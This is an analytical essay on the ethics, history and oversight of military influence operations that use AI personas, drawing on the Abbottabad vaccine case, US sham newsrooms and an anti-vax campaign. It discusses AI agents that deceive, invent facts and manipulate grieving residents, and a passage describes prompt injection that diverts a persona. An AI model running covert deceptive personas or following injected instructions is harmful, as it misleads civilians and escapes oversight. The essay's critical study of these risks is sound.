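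The rivals argument is strongest where an occupier has shut out every honest source. Residents may then get accurate news about the war only if someone disguises its source. As with LC-Cassock, this could justify hiding where accurate news comes from, but it gives no reason to add false news.

### What AI adds

The objections to AI-driven propaganda about liability and consent apply just as well to a sergeant who runs a fake account. *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security* (Rajtmajer and Susser, 2020) therefore seems to overstate its case when it argues that such propaganda raises ethical questions that existing frameworks don't address. But AI does make some old wrongs much easier to commit, and it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for them.

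Spies have always formed false friendships. A human agent can keep up only a few at a time, so an intelligence service has reason to save them for people with valuable secrets, some of whom have joined the conflict and expect deception. An AI agent can befriend everyone on a street at almost no extra cost. It can therefore target civilians whom no spy would have had time for, and who have the strongest claim to be left alone. Miller denies that anyone has a right to send millions of people individually targeted messages disguised as private communication.

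A long conversation also reveals what someone fears and whom they have lost. Appealing to emotion isn't always manipulative. The encyclopedia gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, and fear is an appropriate response to a minefield. It becomes a problem when the emotion doesn't fit the facts or crowds out everything else a person should consider. Suppose a mother tells a persona that her son died at a checkpoint, and it replies that he would have wanted her to name the men responsible. The reply uses her grief to draw out information that could get her killed, and nobody knows what her son would have wanted. Tailoring added little to average persuasion in the British trials, but the average may not show how tailoring affects one grieving person.

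Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. It isn't clear that a language model believes anything, so perhaps it can't lie in this sense. This doesn't excuse the army, because its staff know that the neighbour doesn't exist and want residents to think she does.

Responsibility is less obvious when an agent finds a manipulative tactic that nobody asked for. The encyclopedia describes several approaches to this, including Michael Klenk's, which defines manipulation partly by carelessness about whether an influence gives people good reasons. Under a related approach, designers are to blame if they didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This approach suits an army well because its staff can test an agent before they use it and read its conversations afterwards.

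Promises are a harder case. A human spy who promises an informant that he will look after her children may be lying, but he could also keep his word or feel ashamed of breaking it. When an AI persona makes the same promise, nobody has committed to keeping it, and the persona's operators may not even know about it. Telling the informant that she is talking to a machine doesn't solve this unless the army agrees to honour the machine's promises.

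### A true warning from a fake neighbour

Suppose an army learns that militants mined a farm road overnight. Residents distrust the army and suspect that it issues warnings to clear the roads for its convoys. An AI agent therefore posts as Mariam, an invented neighbour: "The north road is mined. Take the bridge." The warning is true, and the bridge is safe. Different rules for influence operations give different answers about whether the army may send it:

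| Rule | May the army post it as Mariam? | What the army could post instead |
|---|---|---|
| The content must be true | Yes, until someone asks how she knows | Nothing different is needed |
| A machine must say it is a machine | No | An automated alert that needn't name the army |
| The sponsor must be named | No | The same warning under the army's name |
| The army could defend it in public | Perhaps, if no honest warning would work in time | Any honest warning that residents would heed |

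A rule that covers only the content of messages is difficult to follow. The first person to reply to Mariam, the agent's persona, will ask how she knows. The agent can refuse to answer, which looks suspicious, or lie and say that her cousin saw men digging. The rule is also too weak, because it lets the army use the same persona later to share carefully chosen facts about the police.

Requiring the agent to disclose that it is a machine would end the false friendship, but residents still wouldn't know that a party to the war was advising them. Naming the sponsor would give them the information they most need to judge the warning, but some people would ignore the warning because of who sent it.

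Suppose, for illustration, that 100 families plan to use the road, and each family that does has a one in twenty chance of hitting a mine. If the army's own warning keeps 40 families away, the other 60 will hit three mines on average. If Mariam's warning keeps 70 away, the average falls to 1.5. The lie prevents an average of 1.5 explosions, which is a serious reason to tell it.

Suppose that residents later discover who Mariam was, and that the army's honest warnings then keep only 20 families away instead of 40. Each later warning about a similar road would be followed by an average of four explosions instead of three. After two such warnings, the deception would have done more harm than it prevented. If the chance of discovery were only one in four, the expected harm would equal the harm prevented after six warnings, and an army that expects to stay for years will issue many more than that.

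Bok's method begins by looking for truthful alternatives, and this case has several. Soldiers could block the road or put up mine signs. An officer could show photographs to a respected local doctor, who could decide whether to pass on the warning. The army could also post the warning unsigned. O'Neill distinguishes secrecy from deception, and leaving the warning unsigned would conceal its source without falsely attributing it to a neighbour, although some readers will still assume a neighbour wrote it.

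If none of these would work in time, Mariam's warning is probably justified. Skerker excuses LC-Cassock because the CIA was subverting a dishonest press. That excuse doesn't cover Mariam's warning, because neighbours who warn each other about mines are an honest source. But his exception for reasons that the army could justify to its audience might cover it, since a mother whose children stayed off the road would probably forgive the lie.

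She might answer differently if the army asked her about a standing policy of inventing neighbours. Fullinwider explains that a free rider acts on a policy that couldn't continue if it were public, so the test has to cover the policy as well as the single message. A policy might pass if it allowed only true warnings of immediate danger, applied only when there was no honest alternative, and required the army to tell the truth afterwards. A policy that also let Mariam praise the police almost certainly wouldn't pass, because revealing who wrote the praise wouldn't cause any deaths.

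The publicity test has its own weakness, because the army would normally be the one imagining the public's answer. Bok warns that people who are planning a lie find good reasons for it too easily, and she recommends consulting people "of all allegiances" beforehand. An army can't ask a town's permission to deceive it without revealing the deception, but it could describe the policy to people who have fled similar towns, including some who distrust the army, and ask whether they would have accepted it.

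## How errors and exposure cause backlash

Real cases are harder to read than the example of Mariam and the mined road, partly because an army can turn residents against it without deceiving anyone. Backlash, a loss of trust or cooperation that follows an operation's error or exposure, can come about in several ways:

| Route | What happens | Who loses trust |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or wrong message | Residents object to the content, whoever sent it | The apparent sender |
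| Discovery of the fake | People learn that a speaker doesn't exist | The persona, and perhaps strangers online in general |
| Attribution | People learn which government ran it | That government and its partners |
| Spreading suspicion | People suspect honest workers of the same trick | Health workers, aid staff, local officials |
| Dismissal of the truth | People reject accurate messages as fake | Whoever sends the next real warning |

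### The lion and the dog

On 5 September 2017, American forces dropped leaflets over Parwan, the Afghan province that contains Bagram Air Field. The leaflets showed a lion chasing a white dog overlaid with the Taliban flag, which carries the shahada, the Muslim declaration of faith. Faizy and Bengali explain in *U.S. military apologizes for ‘highly offensive’ leaflets it distributed in Afghanistan* that many Muslims view dogs as unclean. The leaflets therefore insulted the same residents they asked to help coalition forces "find these terrorists and eliminate them".

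Major General James Linder, who commanded the special operations task force, apologised and said the design had "mistakenly contained" the image, according to Army Times' *US officials in Afghanistan apologize for ‘highly offensive’ leaflets* (2017). Hours later, a suicide bomber attacked an entrance to Bagram. The Taliban called the attack revenge for the leaflet, The Wire reported. The Taliban claimed to have killed and wounded more than 20 soldiers, while NATO reported a "small number of casualties", according to *Taliban Says Suicide Attack On U.S. Base In Afghanistan Over Leaflet 'Insult'*. The Afghan Defense Ministry complained that the leaflet drop had broken an agreement.

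The Taliban had been attacking American bases for years, so the leaflet may have been a pretext. Nobody has published figures on whether residents gave fewer tips afterwards. Emily Winterbotham of RUSI, a London defence institute, pointed to civilian casualties as a much bigger source of anger (RUSI, *Afghan Defense Ministry*, 2017).

Linder could apologise because everyone knew whose leaflet it was, but the operator of a covert persona who makes the same mistake can't apologise on the army's behalf without revealing that the army ran the persona.

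### The vaccinators of Abbottabad

The best measurement of backlash comes from a spying operation. In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children who lived there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor neighbourhood, then moved to the suburb around the compound. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July.

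The Pakistani Taliban had opposed vaccines since the early 2000s. They now issued religious edicts against vaccinators, and one from June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) uses household survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 to study how parents responded. It counts a dose only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's vaccination card. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born in 2010 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the news, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided afterwards.

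The researchers also compared districts by their 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties, because comparing those two groups alone would mix the effect of the news with the effects of everything else that changed in Pakistan. They expected parents in districts with more Islamist support to hear more of the Taliban's claims, or to find them more believable. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much vaccination changed in each kind of district. Suppose vaccination rises from 50 to 52 percent in a district with little Islamist support and falls from 45 to 41 percent in a district with a lot. The estimated effect is (41 − 45) − (52 − 50), or −6 percentage points.

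The full version does this for all districts at once:

*Y* = *β* × *Post* × *I* + district + birth month + age + other controls

*Y* is 1 if a child has a verified dose and 0 if not. *Post* is 1 for children born after the news, and *I* is the district's Islamist vote in standard deviations. The district term removes lasting differences between places, and the birth-month term removes changes that affected the whole country. What remains is *β*, the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support:

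| First dose | Average share with a verified dose | Extra change (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 points |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 points |
| All three | 24.9% | −5.7 points |

These are falls of 12 to 20 percent from the average, depending on the vaccine. Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell 23 to 39 percent relative to those at the 10th percentile.

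Before the news, vaccination had followed similar trends in districts with high and low Islamist support. Official records show no sign that vaccination drives became rarer where support was high, so the fall there probably came from parents' choices rather than a shortage of vaccinators. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal health worker and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant. First polio doses fell by almost three percentage points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslim girls.

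Polio cases increased too, by 0.83 per district per year for each standard deviation of Islamist support, compared with an average of 0.89. This result is less secure than the one on vaccination because the researchers had data for only four years, one of which was 2014. By then, militants had begun a campaign against vaccination workers that killed seventy of them, and the violence could have spread polio in other ways. The main vaccination results avoid this problem because they cover children born before the killings could have affected them and exclude the tribal areas where the violence was worst.

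The method can't show how far vaccination fell across Pakistan as a whole. If parents everywhere had become equally suspicious, the birth-month term would have absorbed the change and *β* would have been zero.

### How a true accusation supports a false one

The news confirmed that one doctor had worked for the CIA. More people also seem to have started believing that polio drops sterilise children, although the news did not support that claim. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann explain this with a model in which people revise their beliefs as evidence arrives.

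A made-up example shows the logic. A mother thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her village cleric really knows what health workers are doing. If he does know, his accusations have a 90 percent chance of proving true. If he is guessing, they have a 10 percent chance. He accuses vaccinators of spying, and the news appears to prove him right. The chance that he knows what he is talking about is now

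(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

She used to think he was probably guessing, but now thinks he is probably well informed. When he then tells her that the vaccine is dangerous for her daughter, she has more reason to listen, though nobody has given her any evidence about the vaccine.

In this account, the damage depends on somebody being ready to use the news, and the survey results are consistent with this. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the CIA's scheme well and generally supported vaccination, and vaccination fell more in districts where more people got their news from clerics, gatherings and family. It also fell more where more people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. The data on news habits come from a 2013 survey, after the scandal, so they might partly reflect its effects.

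The damage faded at least partly, with a smaller gap among children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began carrying religious rulings and phone videos in which clerics endorsed the vaccines. This may be why parents came back, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

An influence operation might do less harm than the CIA's scheme, depending on whom its personas claim to be. Afridi's team used the role of health worker as cover, and parents who no longer trusted health workers could turn them away. A fake neighbour who praises the bus service puts much less trust at risk, but a persona that poses as a nurse, an aid worker or a compensation clerk carries roughly the same risk as the CIA's scheme.

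### Sham newsrooms in Central Asia

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts aimed mainly at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. They gave data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published their findings in *Unheard Voice* (2022). The covert accounts posed as ordinary people and independent news outlets, praising the United States and attacking Russia, China and Iran.

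The tweets drew little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data both stated openly that they were connected to the US military. Two videos were exceptions, each with hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One of them was a non-political clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert.

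The operators left plenty of clues. Many accounts posted in the first second of a minute, about every 15 or 30 minutes. One persona's face was a doctored photograph of a Puerto Rican actor. Some Russian articles were word-for-word translations from English.

The public learned that the accounts were fake almost three months before it had any official word on who had run them. When the researchers published in August, Twitter said only that the accounts presumably came from the United States and Britain, and the researchers called the covert campaigns' origin unclear. In November, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military".

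No published survey shows how people in the region reacted, but the operators put the reputations of others at risk. The Central Asian accounts mentioned USAID, the American aid agency, 94 times on Twitter and 384 times on Facebook, so its real projects appeared alongside invented reporters. The accounts also promoted petitions for Kazakhstan to ban Russian television channels. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory couldn't determine who started the petitions. If Kazakhs did, their opponents can now dismiss the petitions as an American campaign.

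During the mass protests in Kazakhstan in January 2022, the same accounts rebutted Russian claims of foreign interference. Those claims may have been false, but the accounts were a covert foreign operation. When the operation was exposed, Moscow gained a true story to cite alongside its accusations, as the Taliban had in 2011. The accounts' posts about Russian air strikes that killed Syrian civilians are also now easier to dismiss, even where they were accurate.

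### China's vaccine in the Philippines

The American campaign against China's Covid vaccine may have caused deaths in the Philippines years before the public learned about it. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they shared a slogan meaning "China is the virus". Military staff and contractors worked on the campaign from a base in Tampa, Florida. A parallel campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East claimed that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which the manufacturer, Sinovac, denied. A senior officer told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

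Sinovac's vaccine reached the Philippines in March 2021 and was the main one available there for about a year. By June only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. These figures don't show that the campaign reduced vaccination, because Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate. A dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had already made many of them wary, and China was pressing its claims in the South China Sea.

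Together the fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them, and its reporter Joel Schectman told Democracy Now! that the impact was impossible to measure. A commentary in Fulcrum argues that the campaign "likely exacerbated" the country's difficulties. That is a reasonable judgement, though it is not based on a measurement. The commentary also recalls that Filipinos turned down Chinese vaccines and crowded into centres that offered Pfizer's, so their distrust, whatever its source, had apparently not spread to every vaccine.

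Facebook knew about the operation long before the public did. Its executives told the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the operation's accounts. X later used internet addresses and browser data to link more than 150 accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. An army may therefore keep using a network after a foreign company or another government has worked out who runs it.

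When Reuters reported in June 2024 on an alleged US campaign against the Chinese COVID vaccine, Filipino health workers reacted with dismay and anger, according to Arab News' *Filipino health workers decry alleged US psyop against Chinese COVID vaccine* (2024). The Philippine Senate held a hearing, where Senator Imee Marcos called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

The Pentagon responded with a partial admission. Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document dated 25 June in which the Pentagon conceded to Manila that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The Pentagon admitted "some missteps", called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and told Manila that oversight had improved. Pentagon spokesman Pete Nguyen said publicly that an initial review had found the military was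 not responsible for the troubling posts Reuters had cited. He declined to say whether contractors or other partners had run those accounts, so Filipinos still can't find out which messages came from Washington.

### What AI changes

People made all these mistakes without much help from AI. A current language model might well have caught the problem with the Afghan leaflet if someone had asked it to check the design. Models also write better Russian than the sham newsrooms did.

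But an agent may also invent facts. Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that this tendency could be a major liability. Some of the bots in occupied Ukraine ended up opposing Russia, and the simulated refugee from Darfur inaccurately described the women it was supposed to represent.

AI agents also multiply errors. The Afghan leaflet had one bad picture, which the army could withdraw and apologise for. If a model is wrong about a local taboo, it may repeat the offence in hundreds of conversations, each time in different words. The army would have to find them all before it could correct them, and some residents would already have saved screenshots.

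Outsiders can also expose the operation by diverting an agent from its task. The model receives residents' comments together with its operators' instructions, so a militia member can write a comment that looks like a new instruction, perhaps to publish the agent's talking points or name the other accounts it runs. Engineers call this prompt injection. If an agent with access to the whole network followed such an instruction, a single reply could reveal that the account is fake and identify the network and its sponsor. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent knows and can do.

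Personas that share a model and instructions may share habits that link them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes software that scores every tweet an account has posted for signs of AI writing, then examines the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of high scores. One short post is weak evidence, but a thousand from the same account may show a pattern. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) covers a tool that searches for sudden changes in an account's style, which can mean that a machine has taken over from a person. Other tools in the review combine writing style with records of who follows whom to find clusters of fake accounts.

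Methods for detecting bots are far from reliable. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a test in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated network run by a language model. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that published accuracy scores are often too high because researchers test their detectors on randomly chosen users rather than on real people who post as often as bots do.

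X found the accounts in Tampa through their internet connections and browsers, so better writing wouldn't have prevented their detection. AI can vary a persona's words with almost no effort, but the operators still have to give each persona a separate technical history.

### Five hundred personas for a year

An army can make each persona very hard to catch and still be almost certain to lose one. Suppose it runs 500 personas, each with a 0.1 percent chance of discovery in any month, and replaces those it loses. Over a year that makes 500 × 12 = 6,000 monthly chances. The probability of at least one discovery is

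1 − 0.999^6000 ≈ 0.998

or about 99.8 percent. A single persona with the same odds has only a 1.2 percent chance of discovery in the year.

The 0.1 percent is an assumption, since nobody knows the real rate. The calculation also assumes that the discovery of one persona doesn't change the chances of the others being discovered, which is wrong for personas that share software and staff. If all 500 had the same flaw and were always discovered together, the chance of a discovery in the year would be only 1.2 percent, but the army would lose all of them at once. Real networks lie somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

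Discovering one persona may not expose the network either. A resident may realise that "Mariam" is fake, block her and tell nobody. If each discovered persona has a one in ten chance of leading investigators to the rest, the yearly chance of losing the network is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45 percent. Investigators must still identify the sponsor, and residents must hear about it. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the yearly risk of residents learning that the army deceived them is about 11 percent. If the army stays five years at the same odds, the risk rises to about 45 percent.

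A planner would need to consider both figures, because looking at the 99.8 percent alone would mean overstating the danger and looking at the 0.1 percent alone would mean missing it.

### When nobody was listening

Most exposed campaigns seem to have passed without measurable backlash, probably because few people had noticed them. A resident who never read a persona's posts has no reason to feel betrayed. Reports of an exposure may also appear mainly in English, in newspapers that the campaign's audience doesn't read. Some residents already assume that foreign armies lie to them, so an exposure does little to change their view. Brooking warned in The Intercept that such operations can be embarrassing or counterproductive when the American public finds out, which is a different problem from losing local residents' trust.

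Still, news of a campaign's exposure can reach many more people than the campaign did. Afridi's team vaccinated children in parts of one city, and most of the parents who later refused vaccines had never met anyone on the team. They heard the story because the Taliban had every reason to spread it. A militia in a contested town would have the same reason to publicise a fake account posing as a neighbour, even one with a dozen followers.

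The lack of measured backlash is also weak evidence that backlash didn't occur, because almost nobody has tried to measure it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann could measure it only because Pakistan's statistics bureau was already surveying the same districts before the news broke. Without a similar survey in Central Asia or the Philippines, researchers can count likes on a fake account's posts but can't tell how many people stopped believing posts from real accounts.

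## Who approves these operations and who can stop them

Several people have usually had a chance to stop a network of fake accounts before a newspaper or a militia exposes it. If an American command wanted to run 1,000 AI personas in a foreign town to praise the new police force, its lawyers would probably start with the rules that protect Americans, which are the strictest.

### Keeping it away from Americans

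A statute (FindLaw, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*) forbids the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda "within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit group, traces a similar ban on the whole federal government to 1951. The current version of that wider ban also covers private contractors, and officials who break it can lose their jobs or face criminal penalties.

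Congress added a more specific ban in December 2022, in section 398 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The Pentagon may not fund a clandestine psychological operation "designed to influence" American opinion, politics, policies or media. But an American with family in the town might read a persona's post that wasn't designed for her, and that probably breaks no rule. The U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* requires a senior Pentagon official to run a process to reduce such spillover. That process would be hard to apply to an agent that answers anyone who comments, because the agent can't easily detect that someone writing in the local dialect lives in Michigan.

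None of these rules protects the town's residents.

### Who hears about it, and when

Congress affirmed in section 1631 of the 2019 defence act that the military may run clandestine operations in the "information environment", even far from any fighting. *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019) explains that "clandestine" normally describes an operation meant to go unnoticed, while a covert operation hides who is responsible. Congress used "clandestine" for both, so the 1,000 personas would qualify. Congress also classed these operations as "traditional military activities", which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action by the CIA.

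| Operation | Who authorises it | Who must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA covert action | The president, in a written finding | Congress's intelligence committees | Normally before it starts |
| Clandestine military information operation | The president or the defence secretary | Congress's defence committees | At a quarterly briefing |
| New psychological operations plan | The commander of a combatant command | Congress's defence committees | Within 48 hours after it starts |

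The police campaign could fall under both military rows. Chesney complained in 2019 that Congress had required only the quarterly briefing, and not the 48-hour notice it already required for sensitive cyber operations. Congress added that notice for psychological operations in 2022, four months after researchers exposed the sham newsrooms in Central Asia.

The Pentagon has 48 hours after a plan begins to notify the committees, so they can object but can't prevent the launch. If each persona posts ten replies a day, the network could publish 20,000 before the notice is due. The notice must describe the plan's aims, audience, tactics, staff, cost and expected results. The Pentagon must also report any "change in scope", a term that section 398 doesn't define. If a command replaced 20 human operators with AI agents but kept the same audience and aims, its lawyers could argue that the scope hadn't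 changed.

Somebody in Congress also has to read the notice. Laws required about 1,400 Pentagon reports to Congress in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). In the same article, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. But a model could leave out the awkward part of an influence plan, and the committees would have no other version to compare it with. It can also be unclear which committees should oversee military operations that resemble covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. In *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, Cassidy and Swick (2026) want lawmakers to oversee the Pentagon much more firmly.

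### Who stopped the vaccine campaign

The Washington Post reported in September 2022 that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered commands to account for their clandestine online work. According to Reuters, the review found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had disguised the accounts badly and that officers had too little control over contractors. The Pentagon then restricted messages aimed at broad populations and withdrew parts of a secret 2019 order that had let commanders bypass American ambassadors. It isn't clear whether those limits survived the change of administration in 2025. General Dynamics IT won another influence contract, worth $493 million, in February 2024.

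Reuters reported that at least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign against China's vaccine, without success. It also reported that Facebook eventually complained to the Biden White House, which ordered the military to stop the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021. The military's own approval process had not stopped the campaign, and nobody has shown that Congress played any part in ending it.

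### The Pentagon's rules for AI

US Special Operations Command told The Intercept that all its AI tools come under the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework. Few people have run that framework. Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. A working council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors also found that AI projects don't always follow the guidelines, according to WJCT News' *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

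In June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use of AI and requires testing, but it doesn't mention influence operations. Its privacy and civil liberties provisions concern American citizens. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a resident misled by a persona couldn't sue under it.

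The memorandum also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version excludes cyberspace tools and many unarmed platforms, so personas would fall outside it unless the update changed this. A classified annex might cover them, but the public can't check whether it does.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to rights. Nguyen and Horowitz are less hostile in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, though he doubts people will trust this White House to follow it. The disagreement matters less for influence work, because even faithful implementation would leave the commander who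 wants the campaign as the main judge of it.

### France, Britain and China

France has said more publicly about these operations than most states. In December 2020 Facebook removed fake accounts targeting the Central African Republic and Mali, which it linked to people associated with the French military. Ten months later the armed forces ministry published a doctrine for online influence. It puts these operations under the chief of the defence staff, who answers to the president, and rules them out on French territory. The minister, Florence Parly, also said France would not use them to destabilise foreign elections. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must tell parliament within three days of sending forces to intervene abroad, but a persona campaign run from an office in France probably wouldn't trigger that duty.

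In Britain, ministers can order military operations without a vote in Parliament, and no statute requires them to tell MPs about a psychological operation. MPs can ask questions afterwards if they learn of it.

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, and China has no public equivalent of the American notice. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a contractor that aims personas at Taiwan. American oversight is weak in places, but outsiders can read the rules and see where they fall short.

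### What AI companies forbid

If the command wants to use a commercial model, it also needs the vendor's permission. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits AI-powered influence operations, according to *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also describes an OpenAI rule against building AI personas for covert influence operations. Anthropic's policy still applies when an agent does the work. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) says all such uses "must continue to adhere" to it. On the face of these rules, neither company would allow the 1,000 personas.

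Military customers may get different terms. Anthropic said in 2024 that it might let selected government agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its ban on disinformation campaigns. This was an example, so it doesn't show what every contract permits. Companies can also change their policies. An old version of Anthropic's policy prohibited "battlefield management applications", and the current version took effect only on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

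Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting over who sets these terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered propaganda abroad. But "any lawful purpose" permits a lot of influence work, because the law of armed conflict seldom forbids lying to civilians. If a contract on those terms overrides a company's public policy, the policy's ban on covert personas no longer applies to the Pentagon, one of the customers best able to run them.

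Anthropic has lost business by refusing. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and by May it couldn't sign new defence contracts (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but in September Michael said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

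The June memorandum goes beyond the dispute over permitted uses. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, since troops shouldn't lose a working system mid-battle because a vendor objects. But when Anthropic caught the operators described in its misuse reports, it disrupted their work and, where appropriate, told the authorities. With a military system, the authorities would be the customer, and a vendor that discovered army personas giving families dangerous advice could complain but couldn't switch them off without the government's approval.

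A command can also avoid vendors altogether. The memorandum tells agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial AI, and the developer of a downloadable model can't switch it off once a command or a militia runs it on its own computers.

### What platforms take down

Social media companies have some power over personas, whichever model writes the posts, because personas still need somewhere to post. Meta removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them. The rule applies whether or not the posts are true, so Meta could remove even Mariam's accurate mine warning.

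Platforms sometimes remove influence campaigns linked to friendly governments. Besides the French and American networks, Meta removed hundreds of accounts in 2024 that it traced to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, which targeted American lawmakers and the American public.

Platforms have sometimes protected US military influence accounts or been slow to remove them. The journalist Lee Fang reported in December 2022 that Twitter had put accounts on a protected list in 2017 at the request of US Central Command. Some of them later hid their links to the military, and Twitter left many of them up for years. When Facebook complained privately about the vaccine campaign, Pentagon officials asked it not to remove accounts that they said were for counterterrorism, according to Reuters. These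 cases show that American officials can sometimes negotiate directly with a platform, while a resident of the town has no such contact. They don't prove a double standard, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they give Russia or China a similar private warning.

### Laws that stop at the barracks gate

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. An army and a private contractor working only for it are therefore exempt from rules that would otherwise seem relevant, such as the requirement that many systems tell people they are talking to a machine and the ban on some forms of harmful manipulation. If the contractor also sold the same persona software to shops, the Act could apply to that part of its business.

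The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also leaves out national defence. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI isn't binding, and neither is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed. The declaration asks that armed forces be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a state that ignores this request faces no penalty.

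### Safeguards at ten thousand replies a day

With so few outside checks, much depends on the checks the army builds into the operation. Approving every message would take ten or more full-time reviewers, and they would still make mistakes. If one draft in a thousand is dangerous and reviewers catch 90 percent of those, about one a day gets through. Residents would also have to wait for answers. This level of review makes most sense for the few conversations in which someone could get hurt, provided the software can recognise them.

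Approving themes takes far less time. An officer and a lawyer could approve "the police now answer emergency calls" in a morning. But the agent might then claim that officers reached Mariam's house in ten minutes, which nobody approved and never happened. An army could restrict the agent to a list of checked facts, but someone would have to keep the list current, and a persona that repeats the same few facts soon sounds scripted.

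One compromise is to approve themes in advance and read a sample of messages afterwards. A 5 percent sample of 10,000 daily messages is 500, which takes about four hours to read at 30 seconds each. If ten dangerous replies go out each day, a day's sample has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of including at least one. Over three days, the chance rises to 79 percent. Reviewers will probably find a recurring fault within a week, but dozens of people may have read the bad advice by then.

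Logs make it possible to check these operations. They should record each message, the model and instructions that produced it, and who approved the theme. Storing logs costs little, but protecting them costs more, because a stolen log could expose informants. Keeping less information reduces that danger but makes complaints harder to investigate, so the army would need to store identities separately from messages and delete the two on different schedules.

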